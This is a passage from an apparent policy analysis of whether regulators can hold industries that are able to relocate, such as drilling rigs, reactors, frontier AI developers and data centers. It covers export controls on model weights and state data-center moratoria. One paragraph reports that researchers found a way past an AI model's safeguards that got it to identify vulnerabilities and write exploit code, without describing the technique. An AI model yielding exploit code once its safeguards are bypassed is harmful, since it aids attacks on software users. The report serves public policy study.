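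They measured the cost of regulation by each industry's spending on pollution control, and compared it with trade in the industry's products. They then tested whether the relationship was stronger in "footloose" industries, those that can relocate easily. They used three signs that an industry is hard to move: products that are expensive to ship, so that factories have to stay near their customers; plants with high fixed costs; and firms that cluster together because they benefit from the same suppliers and skilled workers.

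In simplified form, the model is

M = a × P + b × (P × F) + other factors

M is imports, P is the cost of pollution control, and F is how easily the industry can move. The other factors include tariffs, fixed differences between industries, and changes that affected all industries in a given year. If b is positive, higher pollution costs raise imports more in industries that can move easily. Because the model removes fixed differences between industries, it tests whether trade changed more in a mobile industry when its pollution costs changed, rather than simply comparing industries such as steel and toys.

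The study found that, for most industries, pollution control was a small part of total costs and had no clear relationship with trade. The industries with the highest pollution costs also tended to be the least mobile, which helps explain why earlier studies had found so little. When the study separated industries by mobility, higher costs had a significant effect on imports in polluting industries that could relocate. The effect was stronger in trade with developing countries than among rich ones, where pollution rules are more alike.

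These results support the hold-up view in one respect. All the industries operated under US law, so the presence or absence of a government is unlikely to explain why firms responded differently depending on how easily they could move. But pollution rules are stricter and better enforced in some industries than in others, and governments may go easier on firms that threaten to leave, which would make the measured effect too small.

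The study also cannot show that any particular factory moved. Imports can rise because an American firm opens a plant abroad, because a foreign competitor expands, or because an American plant closes and nobody replaces it. Only the first case would resemble a rig leaving the Gulf. A pollution rule that raises costs by 1% or 2% is also much milder than an order to stop work. The study is therefore better evidence about where firms will invest over a decade than about how the owner of an existing installation will respond to an immediate ban.

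### Refusals that nobody attempted

The cases differ in several ways besides mobility, and any of these differences could explain part of what happened. The Gulf ban was temporary and covered a whole class of drilling after a disaster, while the nuclear refusals concerned individual plants. Reactors usually belong to the utilities that sell their electricity, whereas oil companies hire rigs for a period and can end the contract. A rig owner that leaves the Gulf loses one customer, but a utility that abandons a reactor may still have to supply the same homes from somewhere else.

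Counting refusals can also overstate a regulator's power, because regulators choose when to issue them. Suppose a regulator considers ten plants unsafe but expects to win against only four of the owners, so it refuses only those four. If all four refusals hold, a study of formal refusals alone would show complete success and miss the six plants over which the regulator lacked real power.

Counting refusals can also understate a regulator's leverage, because owners may give way before it has to refuse, as some of Australia's offshore operators may do. Few of these concessions are visible to outsiders. In Japan, the costly modifications and the shutdowns at Sendai suggest that the NRA has this kind of leverage, but its initial acceptance of Hamaoka's false data is a reason for caution.

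Orders that a regulator drafts but never issues could help distinguish a confident regulator from a timid one, but agencies rarely publish them. The shutdown order that NRC staff drafted for Davis-Besse became public only because investigators examined the case after the company found the hole in the reactor lid. If the lid had been sound, the records would probably show the company as another owner that had cooperated with its regulator.

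## Whether a frontier AI developer can move out of a regulator's reach

After the 2010 drilling ban, about ten of the 33 idle rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, while the owners of the refused reactors stayed and in most cases tried again. A frontier AI developer shares something with both groups. It can send its most valuable product, a file, anywhere, but it needs many chips to run that file for the public or to train the next one.

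### Copying the weights

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would send them in about 27 minutes, while a drilling rig can take weeks to reach another continent.

A rig owner who moves a rig abroad gives up the work at home, but a developer that sends a copy of its model's weights abroad still has the original. It can keep serving customers under the first regulator while it prepares to serve them from a second country, and an inspector who visited the original servers would find nothing missing. If the regulator later orders the developer to delete the model, nobody can be certain that every copy is gone.

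*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to regulate frontier models separately from other software, one of which is how quickly they can spread. It discusses licensing the deployment of these models, and potentially their development too. The ease of copying models strengthens the case for licensing development, because if a regulator refuses a licence before training, the developer has no model weights to move.

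A copy of the weights is of little use without hardware to run it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding two terabytes of weights takes at least 25 of them. A developer could find that many almost anywhere. Serving millions of customers or training a successor takes far more. The cost of moving, M in the loss formula, is therefore close to zero for the weights but very large for the business that depends on them.

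### Capital, licenses and harm

Training a model is expensive, and the developer can recover the money only by using the model. That investment is sunk, but the developer can move the model, whereas a utility cannot move a nuclear plant. Developers also rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Amazon, for example, is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing. If a developer leaves, the cloud company keeps the data centers. Long contracts limit a developer's freedom to leave, since it may owe the rent whether or not it uses the chips.

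Models also go out of date quickly, which gives a regulator some leverage over a developer even without fixed capital at stake. If a model would earn $1 billion a month for a year before a better one replaces it, a three-month refusal costs the developer a quarter of those earnings, assuming the replacement arrives on schedule. A reactor with 40 years left loses three of its 480 remaining months, and may be able to make them up at the end. Delay therefore hurts an AI developer badly, unless it can serve the same customers from another country in the meantime.

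Few governments license AI developers as operators. No US or EU law requires a company to hold a license before it trains a frontier model, and China's filing procedure applies to services offered to the public. Unlike a British nuclear operator, an AI developer that needs no license could transfer its model weights to a foreign affiliate without the affiliate having to prove its competence to a regulator.

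American proposals differ on whether to change this. Anthropic wants California to be able to ask a court to stop a model that poses a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would resemble an Australian prohibition notice more than a license, because the developer could act until somebody objected. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability applies after the harm, and a court may struggle to collect from a company that has moved its assets abroad.

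The harm from a model can also fall far from its developer. A criminal can use a model built in San Francisco to attack a hospital in Warsaw. If the United States refuses to allow the model, it loses the revenue and jobs, while foreigners get part of the protection. A large country still has many potential victims of its own, so its government has some reason to refuse. But no group of residents is in the position of those who lived near the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, who knew that any accident there would affect them.

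### Threats to leave

AI companies have said several times that they might leave a jurisdiction, usually in response to a proposed rule. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, with duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI still sells there. Altman was threatening to give up a market, which is different from moving the company. A regulator has separate leverage over a foreign developer because it can block the developer from selling to customers in its jurisdiction.

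In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt a developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the leading developers stayed in California.

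OpenAI's attempt to become a more conventional for-profit company led to a more direct threat. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that executives considered a move if the state obstructed the restructuring, on which $19 billion of funding depended. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let a revised plan go ahead, with the nonprofit still formally in control, and OpenAI remained in San Francisco. Both sides compromised, so the outcome doesn't show how much the talk of leaving mattered.

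Manus, a smaller Chinese startup, did move its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It builds AI agents on top of other companies' models and had no frontier model to train, so it needed far less equipment than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and the next month China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The move did not end the Chinese government's claim to a say in what happened to the company.

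Governments may also invite a developer to set up in their territory. In June 2026, after Washington had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, urged the EU in a letter to explore establishing the company in Europe. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pröll offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but conceded that people would doubt it could be done. Two days after the first reports of his letter, the US government lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced closer cooperation with American officials.

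None of the leading American developers has moved abroad, but this is weak evidence that they could not. A developer that gets what it wants by threatening to leave has no need to move, and it can make the threat in private. The two California disputes concern moves to another state, which are much easier than moves abroad. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas would keep its banks, its cloud contracts and most of its legal position, so relocation is a greater threat to a state regulator than to the federal government.

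### The case that an American developer cannot leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the federal government could stop a frontier AI company from leaving and probably would. The essay defines leaving as escaping the US government's leverage. A company that moved its head office to Toronto but still rented American cloud computing would not have left in this sense, because Washington could order the cloud provider to cut it off. To be independent, the company would have to take its chips, money, intellectual property (including model weights) and staff.

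Chips are the hardest asset for a frontier developer to take abroad. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. Carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns it, and the president can tighten the rules without asking Congress. Smuggling would not work at the scale a frontier developer needs. Redwood Research notes that smugglers tend to move chips in batches of a few thousand. The developer would need to move millions, out of data centers that the government can easily watch.

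A frontier AI developer that abandoned its American chips and started again abroad would have trouble finding data centers, because the main suppliers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have nearly all of theirs in the United States. Chip manufacturers also depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the developer. Even a developer with plenty of computing abroad would have trouble replacing its chips as they aged.

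A different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company can hardly relocate without such transactions, since it has to open accounts, sign leases and pay people in its new country. Redwood Research expects that blocking them would be crippling, partly because almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would refuse to help. People who defied either law could go to prison.

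The government could use the same powers to forbid exporting the weights. The company might still send them secretly, since the transfer takes little time, but it would have trouble profiting from them. Redwood Research points out that a highly capable model appearing abroad without a long training run would look suspicious. If the company kept the model hidden to avoid suspicion, it could not sell it.

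The argument is weakest on staff. Redwood Research concedes that these powers probably would not stop individuals from emigrating with their own savings, but argues that hundreds or thousands of employees could not leave unnoticed and that their knowledge alone would not be enough to compete with the firms that remained. The second claim is debatable, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and caught up with OpenAI within a few years. But they had American investors and American cloud computing, which a company fleeing the US government would lack.

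Legal power matters only if a president uses it. Redwood Research expects a frontier developer's departure to cause the kind of shock that would follow if Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announced a move to Canada. Both parties treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security, and Washington has pressured allies before over bank secrecy, sanctions on Iran and chip sales to China. Redwood Research concludes that companies cannot gain bargaining power by threatening to relocate, because officials should not believe the threat.

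In the terms used for drilling rigs, the government can destroy the value of operating elsewhere. Take a developer that would be worth $100 billion if it stayed. It would be worth $90 billion abroad after moving costs if the government let it go, but only $10 billion if the government tried to stop it. Let r be the probability that the government would try. If a regulator threatens to close the developer's American business entirely, the most it will concede is

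L = 100 − [90 × (1 − r) + 10 × r] = 10 + 80r

in billions of dollars. With r at 90%, the developer would concede up to $82 billion, which makes it almost as captive as a power plant. With r at 10%, it would concede at most $18 billion. These figures are invented, but the formula identifies what the dispute turns on. A developer's captivity depends on a decision by the president, which no safety regulator controls.

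### The export controls of June 2026

No developer has yet forced the government to make that decision. The closest case is the June 2026 order that shut off two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order concerned access to the models, not a developer's departure, but it used the first of the two powers Redwood Research describes.

Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an "is informed" letter lets the department impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without public notice or comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order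 as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

This supports Redwood Research's claim about speed, since the executive branch acted alone and one of the world's leading developers obeyed the same evening. The letter also covered the kind of export that relocation would involve. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter restricted "sending or taking" the models out of the United States as well as releasing them to foreign nationals.

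The legal basis was weaker than the company's quick compliance might suggest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on military-intelligence activities by users from listed countries such as China and Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the second ground odd, because the order covered every foreign national and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

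The most serious doubt is whether export controls cover customers who use a model remotely. Somebody who types a question into a chatbot never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing law did not clearly cover it. Weights are a much easier case because both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat them as technology that the regulations can control. The government's position would therefore be stronger against a developer that was leaving than it was against Anthropic.

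Two exceptions could help a departing company. The emergency powers act bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a lawsuit filed on June 23 argued that the Anthropic models qualify. If courts accepted that argument for model weights, the act would be less useful for keeping weights in the country than for freezing bank accounts. The export regulations also exempt software that has been widely disseminated, so a developer might escape them by publishing its weights, although this would also give the weights to its competitors.

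*The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track hardware by serial number but have no comparable way to track software. This is an objection to controlling model weights alone, and it applies less to Redwood Research's argument, which relies mainly on chips.

### A power that does not belong to the safety regulator

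A nuclear regulator can shut a plant under its own authority, but the power to keep an AI developer in the country belongs to the president and the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the June controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. If Congress created an AI safety agency, the agency could keep a developer that disliked its terms from leaving only as long as export officials chose to help.

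A president who thought the safety rules excessive could let a frontier AI developer move some of its work abroad, or more simply tell the regulator to relax them. Keeping a developer at home can also weaken the regulator, because a government that regards the company as vital to national security will be reluctant to let its work be halted. Mexico's government had a similar problem with carmakers, which gained influence after building plants they could not move.

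Recent policy shows how much this power depends on who is in office. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The rule also restricted where companies could put their chips. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) describes one class of approved companies that had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. According to Redwood Research, companies also had to keep at least half their computing in the United States.

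The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, and Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports its formal repeal. Under a standing license requirement for weights, every developer would have known in advance that it could not take them abroad. Without one, the government has to notice a planned departure and issue an order before the company sends its weights overseas. A late order could still make it illegal to move the weights again, because American export law also covers re-exports between foreign countries, but officials would have lost physical control of the copy.

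The government has meanwhile tightened its export controls on chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also covers data centers that provide significant computing to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop customers from using foreign data centers to get around its existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

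The rule would make it harder for American developers to leave, although it was not aimed at them. It excludes qualifying companies with a U.S. headquarters or an American parent from the new license requirement in the five countries. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore could lose the exclusion and need a license for chips it could previously import without one. But the exclusion also makes it easier for American companies to build up computing abroad while keeping their headquarters at home, which could eventually make a move less disruptive.

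### Holding a company without judging its safety

Export controls are meant to limit who may receive a technology and where, while a safety regulator has to decide whether anyone should use it in its present form. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept offering Fable to Americans under the June order, including any who wanted to misuse it. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The Commerce Department exempted those employees when it partly lifted the controls on Mythos two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

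Officials did, however, use the order to seek a safety improvement. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Sacks described this as a serious cyber threat and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. Every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit.

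Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and more help with testing them. On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic was losing customers every day and made real concessions within three weeks, much as the owner of an idle power plant might.

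It is harder to tell whether the refusal held. At Peach Bottom, outsiders could compare the regulator's demands with the company's changes. They can't do that for the June order because the Commerce Department published no terms for lifting it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the government did not explain why it had singled out one company. It suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may be able to issue only private, one-off directives. A developer that receives one may learn how to satisfy the officials involved, but other developers learn very little about what they must do to be safe.

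### China's draft controls and the position of smaller states

China is also trying to keep AI technology at home. It invoked its technology-export rules over Manus after the company had moved to Singapore, and in October 2026 it published draft export controls on AI technologies. A Chinese developer may therefore need its government's permission to take its models abroad, as an American developer may.

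Export controls can do little about weights that are already public, and Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models. Controls would matter more for unpublished models and for the methods of building future ones.

Most countries would gain little from copying either approach. Britain could forbid a London-based developer from exporting its weights, but it could not cut the company off from advanced chips or the dollar. The Netherlands is a partial exception because it has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, though Dutch controls affect chip manufacturers much more directly than AI developers. An American developer with its staff, weights and computing in the United States would not need to move anything if a safety regulator in a smaller country refused its model.

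A smaller country that persuaded a developer to settle there would gain an installation to regulate, but it would start in the weak position Vernon described, as a host that has to offer good terms. Austria wanted Anthropic in Europe because it had seen how easily Europeans could lose access to the models. A government that recruited a developer for that reason would find it awkward to shut off the models itself.

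## How far data centers resemble nuclear plants and offshore platforms

Chips would be the biggest obstacle for a frontier AI developer trying to escape the US government, and they are useless without a data center to power and cool them. Nothing else a developer depends on is as much like a nuclear plant. A data center costs billions of dollars and cannot move, and its neighbors have to live with its noise and its demand for electricity. However, most of the money goes into equipment that the owner can unplug and take away.

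### What a one-gigawatt site costs

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw. The largest AI sites are designed for a gigawatt or more, about the output of a large reactor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt site cost $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia for chips and related equipment. The other $15–25 billion pays for land, buildings, cooling, power connections and other suppliers' hardware.

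The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or $16 billion per gigawatt. A data center therefore costs more than three times as much as the reactor capacity needed to run it, but the part that cannot be moved costs about the same as that capacity. Huang said in November 2025 that Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt had risen with each generation of chips and would probably rise again with the next. If he is right, the removable share of a data center's cost is growing.

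Chips lose value far faster than reactors. Cloud companies charged as much as $8 an hour for a single Nvidia H100 in 2023, and by late 2025 some charged about $2. Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI hardware was improving quickly, while the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic. Over a five-year life, $35 billion of chips loses about $580 million of value a month, whether or not anyone is using them. A temporary stop is therefore very expensive for the owner of a running data center, unless the chips can be used elsewhere in the meantime.

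Moving the chips to another site depends on finding a building with spare power. An older server fits into almost any data center, much as Williamson's rail cars could serve any carmaker. Nvidia's newer systems come in liquid-cooled cabinets that each weigh more than a ton and draw about 120 kilowatts, and most existing buildings were not designed for them. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. While that shortage lasts, the building gives a regulator more leverage than the building's share of the cost would suggest.

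### Owners, landlords and tenants

A British nuclear site has one licensed company, whereas at least four companies are involved in OpenAI's best-known site, in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a data center developer, built it with money from investors including the fund manager Blue Owl. Oracle leases the buildings and supplies the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing. Anthropic uses a large Amazon complex in Indiana that runs on Amazon's chips. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly build and run their own sites.

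Long contracts can expose a tenant to losses on a building it doesn't own. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. Suppose, more simply, that a developer agrees to pay a landlord $10 billion a year for five years, and a regulator closes the site after the first year. If the contract excuses the developer from paying for a site it can't use, the landlord loses $40 billion of income. If not, the developer still owes the $40 billion, and has as strong a reason to satisfy the regulator as if it had built the site itself. Outsiders rarely see these clauses, so a regulator may not know which company it is pressuring.

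Meta divided the risk differently at its Hyperion site in Louisiana. In October 2025 it put the project into a $27 billion joint venture, 80% owned by funds that Blue Owl manages, and agreed to rent the buildings back. The initial leases last only four years, but Meta guaranteed the investors part of the buildings' value if it leaves in the first 16 years. Meta can leave the site much more easily than a utility can abandon a reactor, but it may have to pay to do so.

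No American law designates one of the companies involved in a data center as the operator responsible for the safety of what runs there. Environmental regulators deal with whichever company applies for the permit, which may be a little-known subsidiary.

### Harm to the neighbors

People who live near a reactor mostly fear an accident that will probably never happen, whereas a data center's neighbors put up with smaller harms every day. A large site can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day for cooling, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, an article from an environmental law group that has taken on more than 70 legal matters involving data centers. Fans and generators make noise day and night. Sites that generate their own electricity usually burn gas, which produces fine particles and smog-forming nitrogen oxides.

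Data centers can also harm people farther away by raising their electricity bills. When a utility builds power plants and lines for a data center, its other customers may pay part of the cost. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of those payments for 2025–26 to demand from data centers, and customers across the region paid for them.

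Because of these harms, a developer usually needs several approvals that local and state governments can refuse: zoning approval from a city or county, a connection to the grid, and state permits for water and for any generators that pollute the air. None of these approvals depends on what the models in the building can do. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, notes that dislike of AI itself motivates many local activists but is almost absent from state bills. Of about 470 data center bills in the 2026 legislatures, nearly 90% tried to address or investigate the problems the sites cause. Legislatures had enacted 47 by the end of July, and 16 of those imposed new regulations.

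Some of the bills would make developers set money aside to restore an abandoned site, as American reactor owners already must. Data centers leave no radioactive waste, so the sums would be much smaller. But if demand for AI computing fell, a county could still be left with an empty building and a half-used power line. A landlord with one site and one tenant could go bankrupt as quickly as the last owner of the *Northern Endeavour*.

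### The pauses of 2026

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause new large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stops the state from processing environmental permits for up to a year while officials study data centers' effects on the grid, water and air. The pause covers new or expanded sites able to draw at least 50 megawatts if their applications were incomplete when the order took effect (MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*). Existing data centers can keep running. The pause does not apply to local permits, and it exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

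The order affects a lot of planned construction. Nearly 12 gigawatts of large projects were waiting for grid connections in New York in May, more than 8 gigawatts of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once, so much of this capacity would never have been built anyway. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, a smaller and probably more realistic measure.

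New York's legislature wanted to go further, and on June 4 it passed its own one-year moratorium, with measures to protect households from higher costs (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). The bill would apply from 20 megawatts instead of 50. The Rockland County Business Journal predicted in July that Hochul would veto it because of the executive order. As of December 2 the bill had not yet reached the governor, and supporters were rallying for her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

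Maine nearly acted first. In April its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new sites above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers declined to exempt a project in the town of Jay, which had lost its paper mill in 2023, and legislators failed to override the veto. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers. The Jay project had not been built, so sunk capital cannot explain the governor's reluctance. A town's need for jobs can make a project politically hard to refuse even before construction starts.

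Cities and counties have refused data centers far more often than states have. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws banning or restricting data centers enacted by August. Most of the moratoriums are temporary and give local governments time to write development standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

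Many local governments paused or banned data centers before any developer had applied. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause in August without having received a proposal, after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, had no specific project in view either when it banned new sites through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several more of these preemptive pauses. It is hard to say whether such refusals hold, because there is no particular firm to follow, and a developer who would have chosen Harpersville can look elsewhere.

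### Refusing a site before and after it exists

The formula for a firm's loss shows why timing matters so much. The figures here use Huang's lower estimate of $50 billion for a one-gigawatt site, with $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for everything else. The other figures are invented. The site will earn $65 billion over its life after operating costs. Before construction, starting again in another state costs $2 billion in delay and new permits. Once the site is running, moving the chips out costs $5 billion, including lost earnings, and another building costs $15 billion. If no building is available, the owner can sell the chips secondhand for $20 billion.

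| Stage at which the regulator refuses | Value of continuing here | Best alternative | Most the firm will concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction, with sites available elsewhere | $65bn − $50bn = $15bn | $15bn − $2bn = $13bn | $2bn |
| Building finished, chips not yet bought | $65bn − $35bn = $30bn | $13bn (start again elsewhere) | $17bn |
| Running, with a ready building elsewhere | $65bn | $65bn − $15bn − $5bn = $45bn | $20bn |
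| Running, with no ready building elsewhere | $65bn | $20bn (sell the chips) | $45bn |

A county that refuses a proposed site can extract very little from the developer, because the developer has committed little to the site and can leave. A county that wants no data center may not mind. But a regulator that wanted to change the developer's behavior would have as little leverage as a government bargaining with a rig owner who has equally good work available abroad.

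Once the site is running, the owner would concede at least ten times as much. Even then, it is less tied to its site than a reactor's owner, because if it has a building ready elsewhere, it can move and lose less than a third of the site's remaining earnings. The regulator's leverage also fades within a few years as the chips age, unless the owner installs new ones. Each time the owner replaces the chips, it can put the new ones elsewhere, whereas a reactor's owner chooses a site only once in several decades.

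The $2 billion in the first row assumes that another state would approve the project. If none would, then before construction the developer would stand to lose the whole $15 billion and would concede up to that amount. One county's pause therefore slightly strengthens the next county's position, just as a weak market for rigs strengthens every coastal state's. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the industry worried less about New York than about the precedent. By then, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills. Texas, one of the industry's favorite places to build, has since ordered an audit of data center projects and a pause on connecting them to the grid.

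### Where refused projects go

The clearest evidence that refusing approval sends data centers elsewhere comes from Southeast Asia. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and it did not invite applications again until 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state a few kilometers away across a strait, where capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred within three years. Cheap land and the AI boom would have brought some of that construction anyway. But many of the new sites served customers that would otherwise have used Singapore, so the pause moved a good part of the industry to Johor.

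A developer in Arizona got around a city's refusal without changing sites. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a large data center just outside the city, after residents objected to its use of water and power. Annexation would have brought the project city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, continued under the county's jurisdiction and redesigned the cooling to need far less water, which met part of the residents' objections. State regulators approved its electricity contract in December.

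In October 2025, Microsoft withdrew a data center proposal in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition and said it would look for another site nearby. Three months later, the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data center buildings. Microsoft was already building there and might have expanded regardless, so this is weaker evidence than the Singapore case.

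New York's order is too recent to judge in this way, since a large project takes years to plan and build. National totals do not help much either. Data Center Watch's September briefing links to press reports that opposition had disrupted $68 billion of new projects, but a project that one county blocks or delays may move to another and open slightly later. Some projects may be lost for good, particularly where the developer had found a rare site with power available soon.

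A company can replace a data center with one far away and still serve the same customers, which it could not do with a power station. When someone in New York puts a question to a model in Texas, the distance delays the answer by a few hundredths of a second. Training can take place far from any customers.

### xAI's turbines on the state line

xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, runs a data center in Memphis called Colossus 2 that opponents have tried to stop. A news agency report describes it as a $20 billion project (UNB's *Justice Department moves to dismiss pollution lawsuit against Musk’s xAI data center*). The data center is in Tennessee, but the gas turbines that power it are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

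A company normally needs an air permit before it installs turbines. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. By that reasoning they were mobile units, like drilling rigs. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, told a court that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). xAI had installed 27 by the end of 2025, with at least 495 megawatts of combined capacity. The number was 57 according to later court filings (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)).

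The plant is half a mile from the nearest houses and a mile from an elementary school, and it could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. Residents have separately filed a proposed class action over the noise (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). The pollution also reaches South Memphis, but Tennessee's regulators have no authority over a plant in Mississippi.

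Mississippi then issued a permit in March 2026 for a larger, permanent plant with 41 turbines generating 1.2 gigawatts. About 20 turbines were already running without a permit (E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). Opponents appealed in April, and the state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

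The residents have done better in federal court. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators do not act, and in April the NAACP sued xAI over turbines the company had installed without permits. In May the NAACP asked the judge to shut the turbines down until xAI obtained permits and installed pollution controls. The Justice Department tried to end the case, arguing that stopping the turbines would threaten national security by cutting off power for AI that supports military operations. It added that xAI's Grok is one of only four AI models the government relies on for critical work on top-secret networks (The Next Web's *The US government is defending xAI’s polluting turbines*). Mississippi's governor also asked the court to dismiss the case.

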